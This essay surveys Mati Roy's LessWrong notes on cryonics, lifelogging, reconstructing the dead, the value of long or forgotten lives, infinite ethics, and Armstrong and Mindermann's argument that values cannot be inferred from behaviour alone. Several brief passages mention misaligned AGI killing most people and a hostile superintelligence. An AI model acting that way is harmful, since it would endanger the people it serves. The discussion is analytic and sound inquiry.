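# Mati Roy's LessWrong notes on preferences, values and future minds

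## Who Mati Roy is and what the notes say should be preserved

Mati Roy is a cryonics advocate who writes on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with limited time and money. Most of Roy's writing there is short. Some of it deals with everyday matters, such as why companies have offices, but in many of the notes Roy asks what makes a life valuable, how an observer could tell what a mind wants, and what people should make an AI want. A terminal value, which Roy also calls a "fundamental value", is a philosophical term for something wanted for its own sake. Continued life seems to be one of Roy's terminal values. In *Mati_Roy's Shortform*, Roy mentions having created a Facebook group for moral philosophies that value life in and of itself.

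Cryonics is the preservation of a body or brain at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later technology can revive the person. Roy has signed up with Alcor, an American provider, and argues for cryonics in the LessWrong post *Cryonics is free*. The post names two organisations that offered to preserve brains at no charge, Oregon Brain Preservation and Cryonics Germany.

Several readers disliked the title. Oregon's free service fixes the brain with aldehydes, chemicals that lock tissue in place, and keeps it at refrigerator temperature. Its low-temperature option cost $5,000 for a brain and $15,000 for a whole head. The head of a rival company, Tomorrow Biostasis, added that third parties pay for the free places, and that people with money should leave those places to others who need them. Roy granted that "subsidized" was more accurate but defended using "cryonics" for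 any brain preservation done in the hope of revival.

The same thread shows that Roy most wants to save the brain's structure because, on this view, it holds the information that makes up the person. One commenter objected that fixation kills the tissue permanently, since the proteins can never return to their normal state. Roy replied that future technology seemed more likely to restore life to a fixed brain than to recover the wiring between neurons once traditional cryonics had damaged it.

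That also explains Roy's other main interest, lifelogging, which Emrik and Roy define on a wiki page as intentionally recording one's life, for whatever purpose. Roy's own purpose is to use the record to repair or rebuild an identity that would otherwise be partly or wholly lost, as described on a related LessWrong page, *Lifelogging as life extension*. In a recent comment Roy calls the day a person starts recording "a second birth", after which a future self no longer has a blackout in its history. Matthew Barnett set out the argument at length in *The case for lifelogging as life extension*, and a commenter there credited Roy with getting them to take the idea seriously. The commenter imagined a reconstruction that would start from a rough model of an ordinary person of the period and fill in the details from the lifelog. Roy joked that the lifelogging version of an article called "You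 Only Live Twice" would be "You Only Live 1.5 Times", and seems to expect less from lifelogging than from a preserved brain.

Roy has also run an assistant agency, Pantask. According to *Mati_Roy's Quick takes*, in February 2022 Pantask was recruiting part-time remote assistants at $20 an hour for web searches, phone calls and spreadsheet work, and all its clients came from effective altruism or LessWrong. In *All of Mati_Roy's Comments + Replies*, Roy pitches the agency to charities that cannot afford full-time staff.

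### How to read the notes

A shortform, which LessWrong now calls a page of quick takes, is a user's page of brief notes. Anyone can reply, but only the owner can start a thread. Roy's shortform has 179 comments, and its notes range from jokes to sketches of moral theories.

Question posts, by contrast, each have their own page, and the site separates answers from other comments. In 2020 Roy posted the question *What are articles on "lifelogging as life extension"?* The writer avturchin answered with an article on "indirect mind uploading", and Roy posted a second answer, a reading list that Roy updated until 2022. Under the same post, Raemon, a site moderator, explained that Roy's questions stayed off the front page because Roy posted so many short ones that they would fill it, but encouraged Roy to keep asking.

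Many notes open with an "epistemic status", a line in which the writer states how far to trust what follows. Roy's include "thinking outloud", "a thought I just had" and "speculative, probably simplistic and ill defined". The labels are accurate, and Roy sometimes offers no support for an idea. In July 2020 Roy wondered on the Effective Altruism Forum whether people who refuse vaccines are mostly just afraid of needles. Aaron Gertler asked whether Roy had read any interviews with them. Roy had not, and pointed to a label added to the note, which read "I don't really know what I'm talking about". The notes on reviving the dead deserve the same caution.

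### A ranking of ways to stay alive

At one point Roy listed personal longevity measures in order of priority, calling the order "current intuitions":

1. sleeping well
2. lifelogging
3. research on mind-readers, meaning devices that record thought
4. investing money to buy future therapies
5. staying home
6. signing up for cryonics
7. paying a cook, or keeping weight low
8. hiring the LessWrong writer Wei Dai to research "modal immortality", roughly the idea that if all possible worlds exist, a person always survives in some of them
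9. paying a trainer
10. preserving stem cells
11. moving near a cryonics facility
12. having someone watch for the moment of death
13. funding research on plastination, which preserves tissue by replacing its water with plastic

Roy adds that cryonics comes first for older people. Roy gives no reasons for the order and doesn't estimate how many years any item might add. Nearly half of the items are ways of capturing or preserving a mind, and a recording of the person ranks above a gym trainer. In the one substantial reply, William Walker instead suggested vitamins and other supplements, drugs to lengthen telomeres (the caps on chromosomes that shorten with age), gene therapy and a country with looser drug laws. Almost all of these aim to slow the decay of the body.

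Roy later added lucid dreaming, as a way to remember dreams, and sleeping less to experience more, which Roy called "not really important in the long run". Another LessWrong post, *Longtermism vs short termism for personal life extension*, draws the distinction behind that remark. A short-term analysis assumes the world stays as it is and counts the hours of experience a habit adds, while a long-term analysis considers how the habit changes the odds of ending up in one stable future or another. If there is any real chance of living for thousands of years, a few extra waking hours a week matter much less than a small change in the chance of getting there.

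The third item is the least familiar. In a note of March 2020, Roy argues that thought is by far the most important part of experience that lifelogging cannot yet capture. It would be enough to record brain activity, alongside text and audio, in sufficient detail for later software to work out which patterns went with which thoughts. Roy states two assumptions behind the argument, that death is bad and that lifelogging is a bet worth taking. The argument also depends on how much of a person's thinking today's hardware could pick up even with extremely good software, which the note leaves open. If it could pick up very little, there is not much point in recording yet.

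Roy advises keeping lifelogs in popular, open-source file formats, since these are the most likely to remain readable, and choosing formats that resist data degradation, the slow corruption of stored files. Roy also proposed a yearly "Backup Day" for copying everything to Blu-ray discs and storing them somewhere secure. A reader who was copying a four-terabyte drive at the time said the job was taking 50 hours and that the data would fill about 80 discs, and Roy suggested a Backup Week in response. Roy told another reader, who worried about privacy, that a private copy works just as well as a published one.

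### Computing the past backwards

Lifelogs and cryonics help only people who prepare, and billions have died without doing so. In a shortform note, Roy asks whether anyone could "compute back the Universe" to revive them all. The idea is that if the laws of physics run backwards as well as forwards, a powerful enough computer could work out the past, including the brains of the dead, from a complete description of the present. Roy marks the note "Extremely speculative" and argues that the plan mostly fails.

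Roy assumes that whatever stores a complete description of a region must be larger than the region itself. A scanner inside the region would also have to record itself and its own record, and it would not have room. So whoever does the scanning needs more territory than they scan.

The size of the region is another problem, because the traces of a life spread beyond where the person lived. Light reflected from a face leaves the planet, heat disperses, and after death the matter of the brain scatters through soil, air and other living things. To run events backwards, the computer needs everything those traces have touched. Roy calls this growing region the "info-cone" of the civilisation to be recovered. Its edge moves outward at the speed of light, so a civilisation that begins collecting later can never catch up with it, and part of the necessary information is always out of reach. For example,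 no probe launched today will overtake light that left Earth a thousand years ago and is now a thousand light years away.

Roy allows four exceptions:

- Someone stops the information from spreading in the first place. A cryopreserved brain keeps it in one place instead of letting it scatter chaotically through the world.
- The universe collapses in on itself, so that the region a civilisation can reach grows as large as the info-cone. Roy doubts this one from the start, because a brain destroyed ten thousand years ago may by now be spread over the whole world, and nobody could tell which parts were safe to leave out.
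- An alien civilisation outside the info-cone scans all of it during such a collapse.
- Our universe is a simulation, and whoever runs it computes it backwards.

Roy raises another doubt about the two exceptions that involve a collapse. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into versions, called Everett branches, that can no longer affect one another. Information leaks into these branches too. A scanner in one branch would find evidence compatible with several different pasts, and to recover the true one it would have to compute back from every branch at once. A reader who rejects many-worlds can set this objection aside, but both exceptions still need a collapse, and the universe is currently expanding. Nobody inside a simulation can do anything about the simulation exception, whether or not it is true. Preservation is the only one of the four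 that a living person can act on, so the note is in effect an argument for cryonics, though Roy does not present it as one.

It is an argument for doing cryonics well, because keeping the atoms together is not enough if freezing destroys their arrangement. In *Nectome all that I know*, a 2026 LessWrong discussion, one participant is about 80% confident that a brain simply dropped into liquid nitrogen loses too much for even a superintelligence to bring the same person back.

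A reply to Roy's note offers three more routes, which the replier calls weird:

- send a tiny self-copying robot through a wormhole into the past to collect data on every brain
- find a way to travel between Everett branches, since for every person there is some branch in which somebody cryopreserved them
- use a quantum random number generator to produce every possible mind, each in a different branch

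Nobody knows how to do the first two, or whether physics permits them. The last is attractive because it needs no knowledge of the past, but for the same reason it would produce the dead along with vastly more people who never lived. Nobody in any one branch could tell whether the person who appeared there had lived before.

### Sending the record away

If information is going to leave Earth anyway, somebody could send it in readable form. Roy suggests streaming all of humanity's information into space in the hope that aliens will reconstruct us, and perhaps defend us against a hostile superintelligence built on Earth. Finding the aliens first would let a sender aim the signal instead of broadcasting it in every direction.

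The broadcast could reach a hostile alien AI, but Roy guesses that such an AI would mostly ignore the data, while a friendly one would put it to good use, making the broadcast worth the risk on balance. The whole proposal depends on this guess, and Roy offers nothing to support it. A commenter under *Cryonics is free* was much more worried about copies made from such data. The commenter thought hostile, low-quality resurrection was "almost inevitable" because scammers already clone voices, and saw this as a reason to want a good resurrection by someone friendly as well. The broadcast would also be slow as a defence, since help would take at least twice the signal's travel time to arrive, or more than eight years even from the nearest star beyond the Sun.

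The danger the aliens would be defending against came to weigh heavily on Roy. Alignment means making an AI pursue the values that its makers or users intend, and a misaligned AI is one that pursues something else. Roy's proposals for which values an AI should serve come later; the forecast matters here because it changed what Roy expected to die of. By AGI, artificial general intelligence, Roy generally means AI that can do all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than a human. In a shortform note probably written in 2023, to judge by date ranges that start from 2033, Roy gave these probabilities for the arrival of AGI, or of an AI strong enough to prevent AGI, including by killing everyone:

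| Period | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2033 | 18% |
| 2033–2043 | 18% |
| 2043–2053 | 18% |
| 2050–2070 | 18% |
| After 2070, or never | 28% |

The third and fourth ranges overlap by three years. The figures add up to 100%, so one of the boundary years is probably a mistake for 2053. If so, Roy put the chance of arrival by 2053 at 54%. Roy says the note records predictions without explaining them, so readers can only check them against the outcome. In late 2026, AI models can finish software engineering tasks that would take a human professional a full day, as *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* reported earlier in the year.

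In the rest of the note, Roy describes feeling sick to the stomach about AI timelines for the first time and imagining a drone already on its way while the phone and internet go dead, but says the fear is not debilitating. Roy still supported cryonics but was turning more attention to AI. Roy had once thought inadequate cryopreservation was the most likely cause of Roy's own death, but now thought it was misaligned AGI, which would probably kill most people alive.

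## What a life is worth if it is forgotten, repeated or painful

Roy wants to live for a very long time. In several LessWrong notes, Roy tries to work out whether a long life would still be worth having if the person kept forgetting it, if it repeated itself, or if it was spent in agony.

### Days that nobody remembers

In *For what X would you be indifferent between living X days*, a question post from about September 2020, Roy asks readers to compare a life of 10 ordinary days with a life of X days in which the person forgets each day when it ends. Readers have to say how large X must be for the two lives to seem equally good. Roy adds the word "terminally", so readers should ignore anything useful that the days lead to.

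Readers gave very different answers. One put X between 11 and 20, because ten days is too short for experiences to build on one another, so little is lost by forgetting. This reader knew people with severe memory problems who enjoyed life at least 10%, and perhaps 80%, as much as they might have with their memories intact. The 10% figure would put X at 100, so the answer relied on the higher one. The same reader expected a far bigger gap if the ordinary life lasted 10 or 50 years. Another reader said about 10,000, provided the days were meaningfully different, and another said that no X is large enough.

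Roy thinks a small X commits you, on at least some views of personal identity, to valuing short-lived copies of yourself a lot, because a day you will forget is much like a copy of you who lives for one day and then disappears. A large X means you hardly value moments you completely forget, which presumably include some dreams and some hours of drug intoxication.

One objection was that forgotten moments usually leave something behind, such as income or a replaced lightbulb. Roy replied that these benefits are instrumental and outside the question. In the thought experiment, forgetting also erases unconscious changes in habits, though Roy wondered how often forgetting does this in practice.

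A commenter then asked whether anyone who gives a very large X must think that all mortal lives are worth very little, since the dead remember nothing. The reply was that such lives have no value to the dead, though they may have great value to others. The commenter asked why, in that case, each option isn't worth zero, since you end up dead either way. The answer was "I'm alive now, and will be until I'm dead", and a living person has preferences about what happens before death. That seems right, but it also supports a small X, because the person who wakes on forgotten day 4,000 is alive too and has preferences about that day. Anyone who thinks death doesn't cancel the value of a remembered life needs some other reason to think that forgetting cancels the value of a day.

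In *Short, Extreme, Forgotten Torture vs Death*, burrito (2021) asked LessWrong readers to choose between the two, and the commenter ike picked the torture. People who put almost no value on forgotten pleasures should find that choice easy, unless they think forgotten pain counts for more than forgotten pleasure.

### Roy's two theories

In the same thread, Roy names two incompatible moral theories that seem plausible, all else being equal. The first is that a life is worth as much as its longest instantiation, and shorter instantiations are irrelevant. The second is that finite lives have no value. "Instantiation" here seems to mean a stretch of life, or a copy of the person, held together by memory.

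If only the longest stretch counts, no X is large enough to make the forgetful life as good as the ordinary one. The forgetful life consists of X separate one-day stretches, so it is worth one day, while the ordinary life is worth ten. Counting the years before the experiment doesn't change this, because the forgetful life adds one day to them and the ordinary life adds ten. If finite lives are worthless, so are both options, and a person should be indifferent between them at every X. The answers of 11 to 20 and 10,000 fit neither theory, because those answers depend on forgotten days adding up.

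Someone unsure between the two theories should take the ten ordinary days, because they are better if the longest stretch counts and no worse if finite lives are worthless. This is an easy case of moral uncertainty, which means giving some credence to each of several conflicting moral theories. The choice is harder if the person also gives some credence to the view that every day counts equally, remembered or not. If p is the credence in that view, q is the credence in the longest-stretch theory, and a day has the same value on both, then a forgetful life of X days is worth pX + q and the ordinary life is worth 10p + 10q. The forgetful life is therefore better when X exceeds 10 + 9q/p. A person who is 50% confident in the longest-stretch theory and only 1% confident that every day counts should choose the forgetful life if it lasts more than 460 days. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can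 compare values across theories this way.

Both theories have harsh consequences. Suppose a woman loses all her memories at 50, then lives happily for another 30 years. If only the longest stretch counts, those 30 years add nothing to the value of her life. The claim that finite lives are worthless is even harsher, and Roy gives no argument for it. Nagasawa's *Pro-Immortalism and Pro-Mortalism* describes the usual argument for a similar position: if death is the end, nothing we do will matter in millions of years, so only an immortal life can be meaningful. But something can matter now even if it won't matter in millions of years.

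### Counting subjective years

Roy's note on how to count "subjective years of life" also treats memory as central. A brain running at twice the normal speed lives two subjective years in each calendar year. Coma, unconscious sleep and time in cryonic storage don't count, and dreams count only if the person remembers some of them. For other animals, Roy would compare each brain's speed with the normal speed for its species.

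Greatly expanded minds are harder to compare. Roy considers measuring subjective time by the information a mind processes, but a planet-sized brain would then live through a huge amount of subjective time every year. Roy prefers to define a future subjective year as the amount of experience that would be as valuable to Roy as a year is now. This is convenient for Roy, who claims no "intrinsic" diminishing returns on experience, but Roy admits that it fails for people who have them. The definition is also circular as a way of finding out what long lives are worth, because it already uses the value of experience to measure their length.

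A commenter reported a poll in which an hour of childhood felt as long as a day to a week of adulthood. That would put the midpoint of a human life, as people experience it, in the teens. The commenter added that adult experiences are duller and more alike.

### Lives that repeat

Roy uses "loop" to mean a life that returns to an earlier state and then replays in exactly the same way. Roy sees no value in repeating the loop because nothing new happens, and therefore thinks a life that loops forever is worth only as much as one pass through the loop. As support, Roy points out that a person inside a loop can't tell how many times it has already run. Someone replied with the same point about eternal recurrence, that however many times a life repeats, the person living it counts only one.

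The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this the indifference view in *Duplicating the Universe* (2015) and contrasts it with a summative view, on which duplicating a good thing doubles the goodness. Someone who holds the summative view can agree that nobody in the loop notices the repetition. Two people in distant galaxies who happened to live identical happy lives wouldn't notice each other either, but many of us would still count two happy lives. Such a case may be real. Schwitzgebel points out in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* (2023) that standard physics makes it plausible that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many near-duplicates of each of us.

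The philosopher Ben Bramble has defended a related view, that purely repetitious pleasures add nothing to a person's life. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) argues that this view faces a dilemma. If repeated pains still count, pleasure and pain affect well-being in implausibly different ways. If they don't, a life of eternal pleasure can be no better than a life of eternal suffering. Roy's rule about loops covers pain as well as pleasure, so it faces the second problem. Most philosophers would take that as a reason to drop the rule, but Roy seems willing to accept this consequence.

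### Why living forever takes a bigger brain

Roy thinks immortality requires a person's identity to survive as well as an unbroken chain of experience, which means keeping past memories or at least integrating them in some way. The information in the person's mind then keeps growing, and if a given amount of matter can hold only so much information, the brain must grow too. Roy concludes that being immortal means one day becoming a "Jupiter brain", a hypothetical computer the size of a planet. There is also a shorter argument that the brain must grow. A brain that stores N bits has at most 2^N possible states, so if it never grows, it must eventually return to an earlier state, and the person then loses every memory formed in between.

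A commenter objected that learning condenses memories into compact models, so a mind wouldn't need an exact record of everything even over astronomical timescales. Roy replied that the point still stands, which is right because compression only delays the problem. A compact model of fixed size has a finite number of states, and one that keeps growing, however slowly, will eventually outgrow any given brain.

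The commenter was more worried about value drift, a gradual change in what a person or system fundamentally wants, because preventing it might require a lot of extra machinery. But the commenter added that drift in individual people might be harmless or even good. Roy answered that the note was about identity, since you could keep the same values while forgetting your whole life. Roy also gave two reasons to resist drift: you are more likely to achieve your goals if you keep wanting them, and most people would probably want to keep their fundamental values for their own sake.

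The commenter disputed both of Roy's reasons. Keeping your goals helps you when you have to compete for what you want, the commenter argued, but an all-powerful agent in charge of the world could remove that advantage. The belief that people want fixed values rests mostly on the same argument about competition. People might turn out to prefer changing, while the agent kept its own values fixed and stopped anyone from drifting into madness. The thread ends there. Roy's first reason does depend on what kind of world the person lives in. The second is a claim about human psychology, and neither Roy nor the commenter offered evidence on it.

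Bernard Williams raised a related problem in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), an essay on a play by Karel Čapek whose heroine has been 42 for three hundred years and no longer cares about anything. Williams argued that an endless life would either become boring, because a person with a fixed character runs out of things that matter to them, or change the person so much that they had no reason to want it in the first place. *The Immortal's Dilemma* (2015), also by Schwitzgebel, ends with a similar choice between repeating the same things forever with amnesia and becoming something unfathomably alien.

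Roy rejects amnesia, which leaves the option of becoming an alien being. Schwitzgebel asks why you should care about such a being's future any more than a stranger's, and Roy would presumably answer that it remembers being you. But if values can survive the loss of memories, the reverse is probably true too, so a Jupiter brain could remember every day of Roy's life without sharing any of Roy's values.

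### Endless torture and diminishing returns

Roy claims to prefer an immortal life of torture to any finite life, and people often respond by inventing tortures bad enough to change Roy's mind. Roy replies that the worst possible torture would probably be static, or a loop a few seconds long, so it wouldn't count as immortality. To count, the torture would have to vary and the victim would have to remember it.

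A mind that keeps growing could suffer in endlessly new ways at close to full intensity. Someone had tried to reassure Roy that endless suffering must be fairly mild, because if the worst possible suffering is written as 1111111, varied suffering has to include states such as 1111110 and 1111101, each slightly less intense. But seven digits allow only 128 states, too few for an endless life. If the mind grows, as Roy says it must, the strings get longer. With a thousand digits, there are a thousand strings that each have a single zero, and all of them represent suffering close to full intensity.

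Someone else suggested that a brain that can change would eventually adapt to the torment. Roy thought it could just as well change in ways that prevented adaptation, and a commenter imagined a superintelligent devil who keeps enlarging the parts of the victim's brain that feel pain.

Most people who reject Roy's preference probably do so because they think a day of extreme torture makes a life worse, not because of anything about infinity. If so, endless days of it make the life endlessly worse. Roy seems to think that each new experience adds something even when it is agony. The LessWrong post *Death vs Suffering* sorts people by whether they think the worst thing that can happen to someone is to die or to suffer extremely, and Roy is strongly in the first group. Roy does not discuss whether someone a thousand years into the torture would still agree, which matters a great deal for a preference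 about one's own future.

Even if every new experience has positive value, an endless life need not have infinite value. Roy came to suspect this while thinking about someone who counts the natural numbers forever. Each number is new, so the life is not a loop, but the person is always carrying out the same simple pattern. The value of going on might shrink so quickly that the total stays finite. Suppose the first century is worth 1 and each later century half as much as the one before:

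1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2

Each century closes half of the remaining gap to 2, so the total never goes above it. Three fresh and varied centuries worth 1 each would beat this eternity. Now suppose instead that the second century is worth 1/2, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4 and so on:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...

Here the third and fourth centuries together add more than 1/2, as do the next four centuries and the eight after those. The total eventually passes any number, though it takes 12,367 centuries to reach 10. In both cases the value of each new century shrinks towards zero, so whether an endless life has infinite value depends on how fast the returns diminish.

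*Is death bad?* (2018), a blog post, suggests measuring whether extra years of life have diminishing returns by asking people to choose between 25 more years of healthy life for certain and an even chance of 60 more years or imminent death. The gamble offers 30 years on average, so people who refuse it may value the later years less, or they may just dislike risk. The post also suggests that returns fall faster for satisfaction with life as a whole, since a second Olympic gold is probably less satisfying than the first. Answers about decades would be weak evidence of how people would value more life after ten thousand years.

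Roy called the counting idea "pretty far from my views up-to-now" and had not evaluated it much. It wouldn't change Roy's preference for some kind of everlasting torture over any finite life, but the torture would "need to be more creative".

A commenter proposed measuring the novelty of a life by the Kolmogorov complexity of a complete, moment-by-moment record of the person's states of mind, meaning the length of the shortest computer program that could produce that record. A life spent repeating a loop or counting forever would score low however long it lasted, as Roy would want, because a short program could generate it. In a follow-up, the commenter compared minds watching a blank white plane, noise that a program generates from 256 random bits, and truly random noise. The generated noise can be described by the program and its 256 bits, but a mind that registered every flicker of the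 truly random noise would need an ever longer description, even though nobody watching could tell the two kinds of noise apart. A life spent watching truly random noise would therefore score highest. The commenter also acknowledged that Kolmogorov complexity is impossible to compute in general.

### A perpetual 1900

Roy's comparison of historical years, offered as "a fun thought", shows how much weight Roy gives to the length of a life compared with its comforts. Roy asks what income would make you prefer a perpetual 2020 to a perpetual 2021 on a median income. You can chain such answers to compare years that are far apart. Roy would rather live in a perpetual 2021 on a median income than own everything in a perpetual 1900. Roy guesses that human history contains between one and five jumps of this size and jokes that we have already lived through a few singularities.

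Roy then makes the comparison in years instead of money. Assuming that finite lives have any value, Roy thinks between 101 and 200 years in a perpetual 1900 would be as good as 100 years in a perpetual 2020. So at most another hundred years would make up for living in 1900, though owning the whole world would not. These results are compatible because the richest person in 1900 couldn't buy antibiotics at any price, while extra years are worth something to Roy in any period. Roy adds that, measured in years, no singularity will ever come, because Roy would never prefer a finite life to an infinite one, however good the finite life or bad the infinite one.

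### When any chance of forever outweighs everything else

If an endless life has infinite value, then so does any chance of one, because any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinity. Joe Carlsmith illustrates this in *On infinite ethics* with two buttons. The blue button turns a miserable world into a utopia that lasts trillions of years. The red button might create a utopia that lasts forever, but the chance is one in Graham's number, which is far too large to write out. Expected value, the average outcome weighted by probability, favours red. It still favours red if pressing the button also tortures a vast number of kittens, or if the prize is a single, barely conscious, slightly happy lizard that floats in space for eternity. Carlsmith calls people who accept this "infinite fanatics", and argues that they can't avoid the problem by saying that they never face such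 choices, because nobody can be certain that infinite payoffs are impossible.

Roy's preference for infinite lives compares certain outcomes, so it doesn't strictly commit Roy to pressing red. A person could prefer any endless life to any finite one and still refuse to gamble on a small chance of an endless one. But Roy calls the value infinite, and using an infinite value in an expected-value calculation gives Carlsmith's result.

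Such a calculation can't even help with ordinary longevity decisions. A 50% chance of living forever and a one-in-a-billion chance both have infinite expected value, so it gives no reason to rank good sleep above funding plastination, as Roy does. We could instead choose whatever gives the best chance of living forever and use finite goods only to break ties, but finite goods would then almost never matter, because exact ties would be so rare. Another LessWrong post, *How much should we value life?*, estimates that for someone who expects to live 50 more years and values their life at $10 million, the risk of death from driving costs about $250 a year, which makes driving well worth it. Under the tie-breaking rule, staying home, which is fifth on Roy's list of longevity measures, would always be better than a pleasure trip that reduced the chance of living forever at all.

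Roy distinguishes two reasons for discounting the future. The value discount makes later years worth less because people do the most enjoyable things first. The epistemic discount reflects the chance of not being there, for example because somebody shuts down the simulation we might live in. Roy thinks it is a category error to ask what the value discount "should" be, since "should" applies to actions and not to values. The epistemic discount matters here because a constant risk of death, however small, makes the chance of living forever exactly zero. The chance is also zero if the risk is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. But if the risk halves every century, starting from 1/2, about 29% of people would live forever. Carlsmith notes that current science suggests the speed of light and entropy limit us to finite effects. An ever-growing brain would also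 need endless matter. But the fanatic needs only a small chance that current science is wrong.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, compares saving one life for certain with funding research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives, and expected value favours the research. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* describes two ways to avoid this. One is to ignore very small probabilities, such as those below one in a trillion. The other is to hold that value approaches a ceiling as the amount of good grows, as in the series that adds up to 2. Roy's thought about counting forever suggests a ceiling, but Roy would apply it only to monotonous lives, so a creative enough eternity would still have infinite value. Being unsure which theory is right doesn't help much either. If you give even 1% credence to the view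 that endless life is infinitely valuable and then average across theories, that view outweighs all the others.

Critics often call arguments like these "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward that you can't quite rule out. Roy complains that the label has become a "semantic stop sign" that people use to dismiss anything with a large payoff. By that standard, Roy says, every start-up is mugging its investors. This is a fair complaint about loose use of the label. But start-ups succeed often enough for an investor to back many of them and expect a few to pay off, and the payoffs are finite, whereas someone who pressed Carlsmith's red button for trillions of years would almost certainly never win. Cryonics could be a reasonable bet, like a start-up, if its chance of working is a few percent and a longer life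 has large but finite value. If a longer life had infinite value, cryonics would be worth any finite price however small its chance of working, which is the kind of reasoning the label was meant for.

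## How to tell what a person or an AI values from what it believes

Two people who argue about cryonics may differ over facts or over values. Better evidence about brain preservation could settle the argument if one thinks revival has a 5% chance of working and the other thinks it has none, but not if they agree on the odds and only one of them wants a much longer life. In a shortform note, Roy complains that people say "disagree" in both cases, which makes it harder to understand each other. A reader suggested keeping "disagree" for beliefs and saying "dislike" for values. When the meaning might be unclear, Roy prefers to say "I have a different model" or "I have different values".

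Roy's wording is safer because people can have different values without disliking anything. Two donors may both care about reducing poverty and animal suffering, and differ only in how much progress on one they would give up for progress on the other.

### What discount rate should you have?

Roy distinguishes an epistemic discount on the future, which depends on what a person believes, from a value discount, which depends on what they care about. This is why Roy thinks "should" doesn't apply to the value discount.

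This assumes a view of ethics that philosophers usually trace to David Hume, in which you can use reason to work out how to get what you want, but not what to want. "You should save for retirement" then means that saving serves something you care about. If you don't care what happens to you at seventy, the advice doesn't apply.

People who think that some desires are irrational or wrong in themselves would reject this. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. The man has made no factual mistake, but Parfit thought the preference was irrational. The economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that it was "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones. Ramsey was writing about how much a nation should save, and that "should" makes sense even under Roy's rule,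 because setting a discount rate for a whole country is an action.

Roy's example of a value discount is that people do the most enjoyable things first. But this discount partly reflects a belief, since someone who values enjoyment equally at every age would also discount later years if they expected less enjoyment in them.

It is hard to tell from people's choices whether they discount the future because they might not live to see it or because they care less about it. Suppose one person has a 2% risk of death every year and cares equally about all years. To them, a year of life 30 years from now is worth 0.98^30, or about 55%, of a year now. Another person is certain to survive but cares 2% less about each successive year. They also value that later year at 55% of a year now, so the two would make the same choices about the future.

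### Does a cat classifier want to find cats?

Roy also asked about a much simpler system, a program that classifies pictures by whether they show a cat. Can we meaningfully say that this cat classifier values classifying cats, even though it sometimes gets them wrong?

Someone replied that if we already know a classifier is a cat classifier, no test can separate its values from its beliefs, because it says "yes" exactly when it believes it sees a cat. But if we don't know what it is for and it says "no" to a picture of a cat, it could be a cat classifier that has made a mistake or a dog classifier that is right. The replier suggested showing it the same animal at higher resolution or from another angle, arguing that better evidence changes beliefs but not values. A cat classifier will probably change its answer to "yes", while a dog classifier will probably still say "no".

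The replier pointed out that this assumes mistakes are random and fairly rare. A cat classifier that mistakes hairless cats for another animal could keep outputting "no" however sharp the picture, and we would wrongly conclude that it isn't a cat classifier.

Roy answered that the problem affects every system if we can only watch its behaviour. From the outside, the classifier could be a human mind that wants a flourishing human life but reasons so badly that all it ever does is say "cat" when it sees one, expecting this to bring it that life. Roy took the idea from Armstrong and Mindermann's 2017 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

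### Why any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent with three mathematical objects:

- The policy, π, is the full map from what the agent observes to what it does. For the classifier, it is a list of all possible pictures with the answer the program gives to each.
- The reward function, R, stands for the agent's values. It gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1.
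- The planner, p, is the process that turns values into a policy, so that p(R) = π. It includes the agent's skill, and also its biases and false beliefs.

An observer sees only an agent's policy and has to work out its planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict everything the agent will do. Even then, every reward function fits, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward.

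For example, suppose a classifier sees 100 pictures of cats. It answers "cat" to 95 of them and "not a cat" to the other five, which show hairless cats. At least three accounts fit all 100 answers:

| What it values | How it chooses | Mistakes by its own values |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling every picture correctly | Picks the answer it expects to be best, but doesn't recognise hairless cats | 5 |
| Giving exactly the answers it gives | Picks the best answer every time | 0 |
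| Labelling every picture wrongly | Picks the answer it expects to be worst, and doesn't recognise hairless cats | 95 |

How we should help the classifier depends on which account is true. If the first is true, we should teach it about hairless cats. If the second is true, we should leave it alone, and if the third is true, we should make it mislabel the other 95. Showing it a sharper picture doesn't settle the question. If it now says "cat" to a hairless cat, we can keep the second account by adding that it values saying "cat" to sharp pictures of hairless cats and "not a cat" to blurry ones. The replier's test works only if we already assume that better evidence leads to fewer mistakes.

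Armstrong and Mindermann call some of these accounts degenerate, and give three that an observer can build from any policy at all:

- The agent values nothing, and its planner simply follows the policy.
- The agent values following the policy, and its planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent values not following the policy, and its planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

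Occam's razor, the usual way to choose between theories that fit the same facts, favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so an account counts as simple if a short program can produce it. Any account of an agent has to produce the agent's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. The degenerate accounts add only a line or two to that description, so they are about as short as an account can be.

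A sensible account of a human probably has to be longer, because it must also specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains only the prices people offered, so a sensible account would also have to include how much of each price was bias.

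Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, and critics on LessWrong have attacked it. They argue that the shortest way to produce a person's behaviour might be to run their real planner on their real values, which would make the degenerate accounts slightly longer than the true one. They also say that the same reasoning would stop physicists from finding laws of nature, since "whatever happened was bound to happen" fits every observation. This is good criticism of the conjecture, but it doesn't address the third row of the table, which reverses both the values and the planner. A program that picks the worst option is as short as one that picks the best, so simplicity gives no reason to think that people want what they seem to want rather than the exact opposite.

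Guessing wrong could lead to very bad outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result showing that whatever an AI does without knowing the reward function, it falls short of the best outcome on some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

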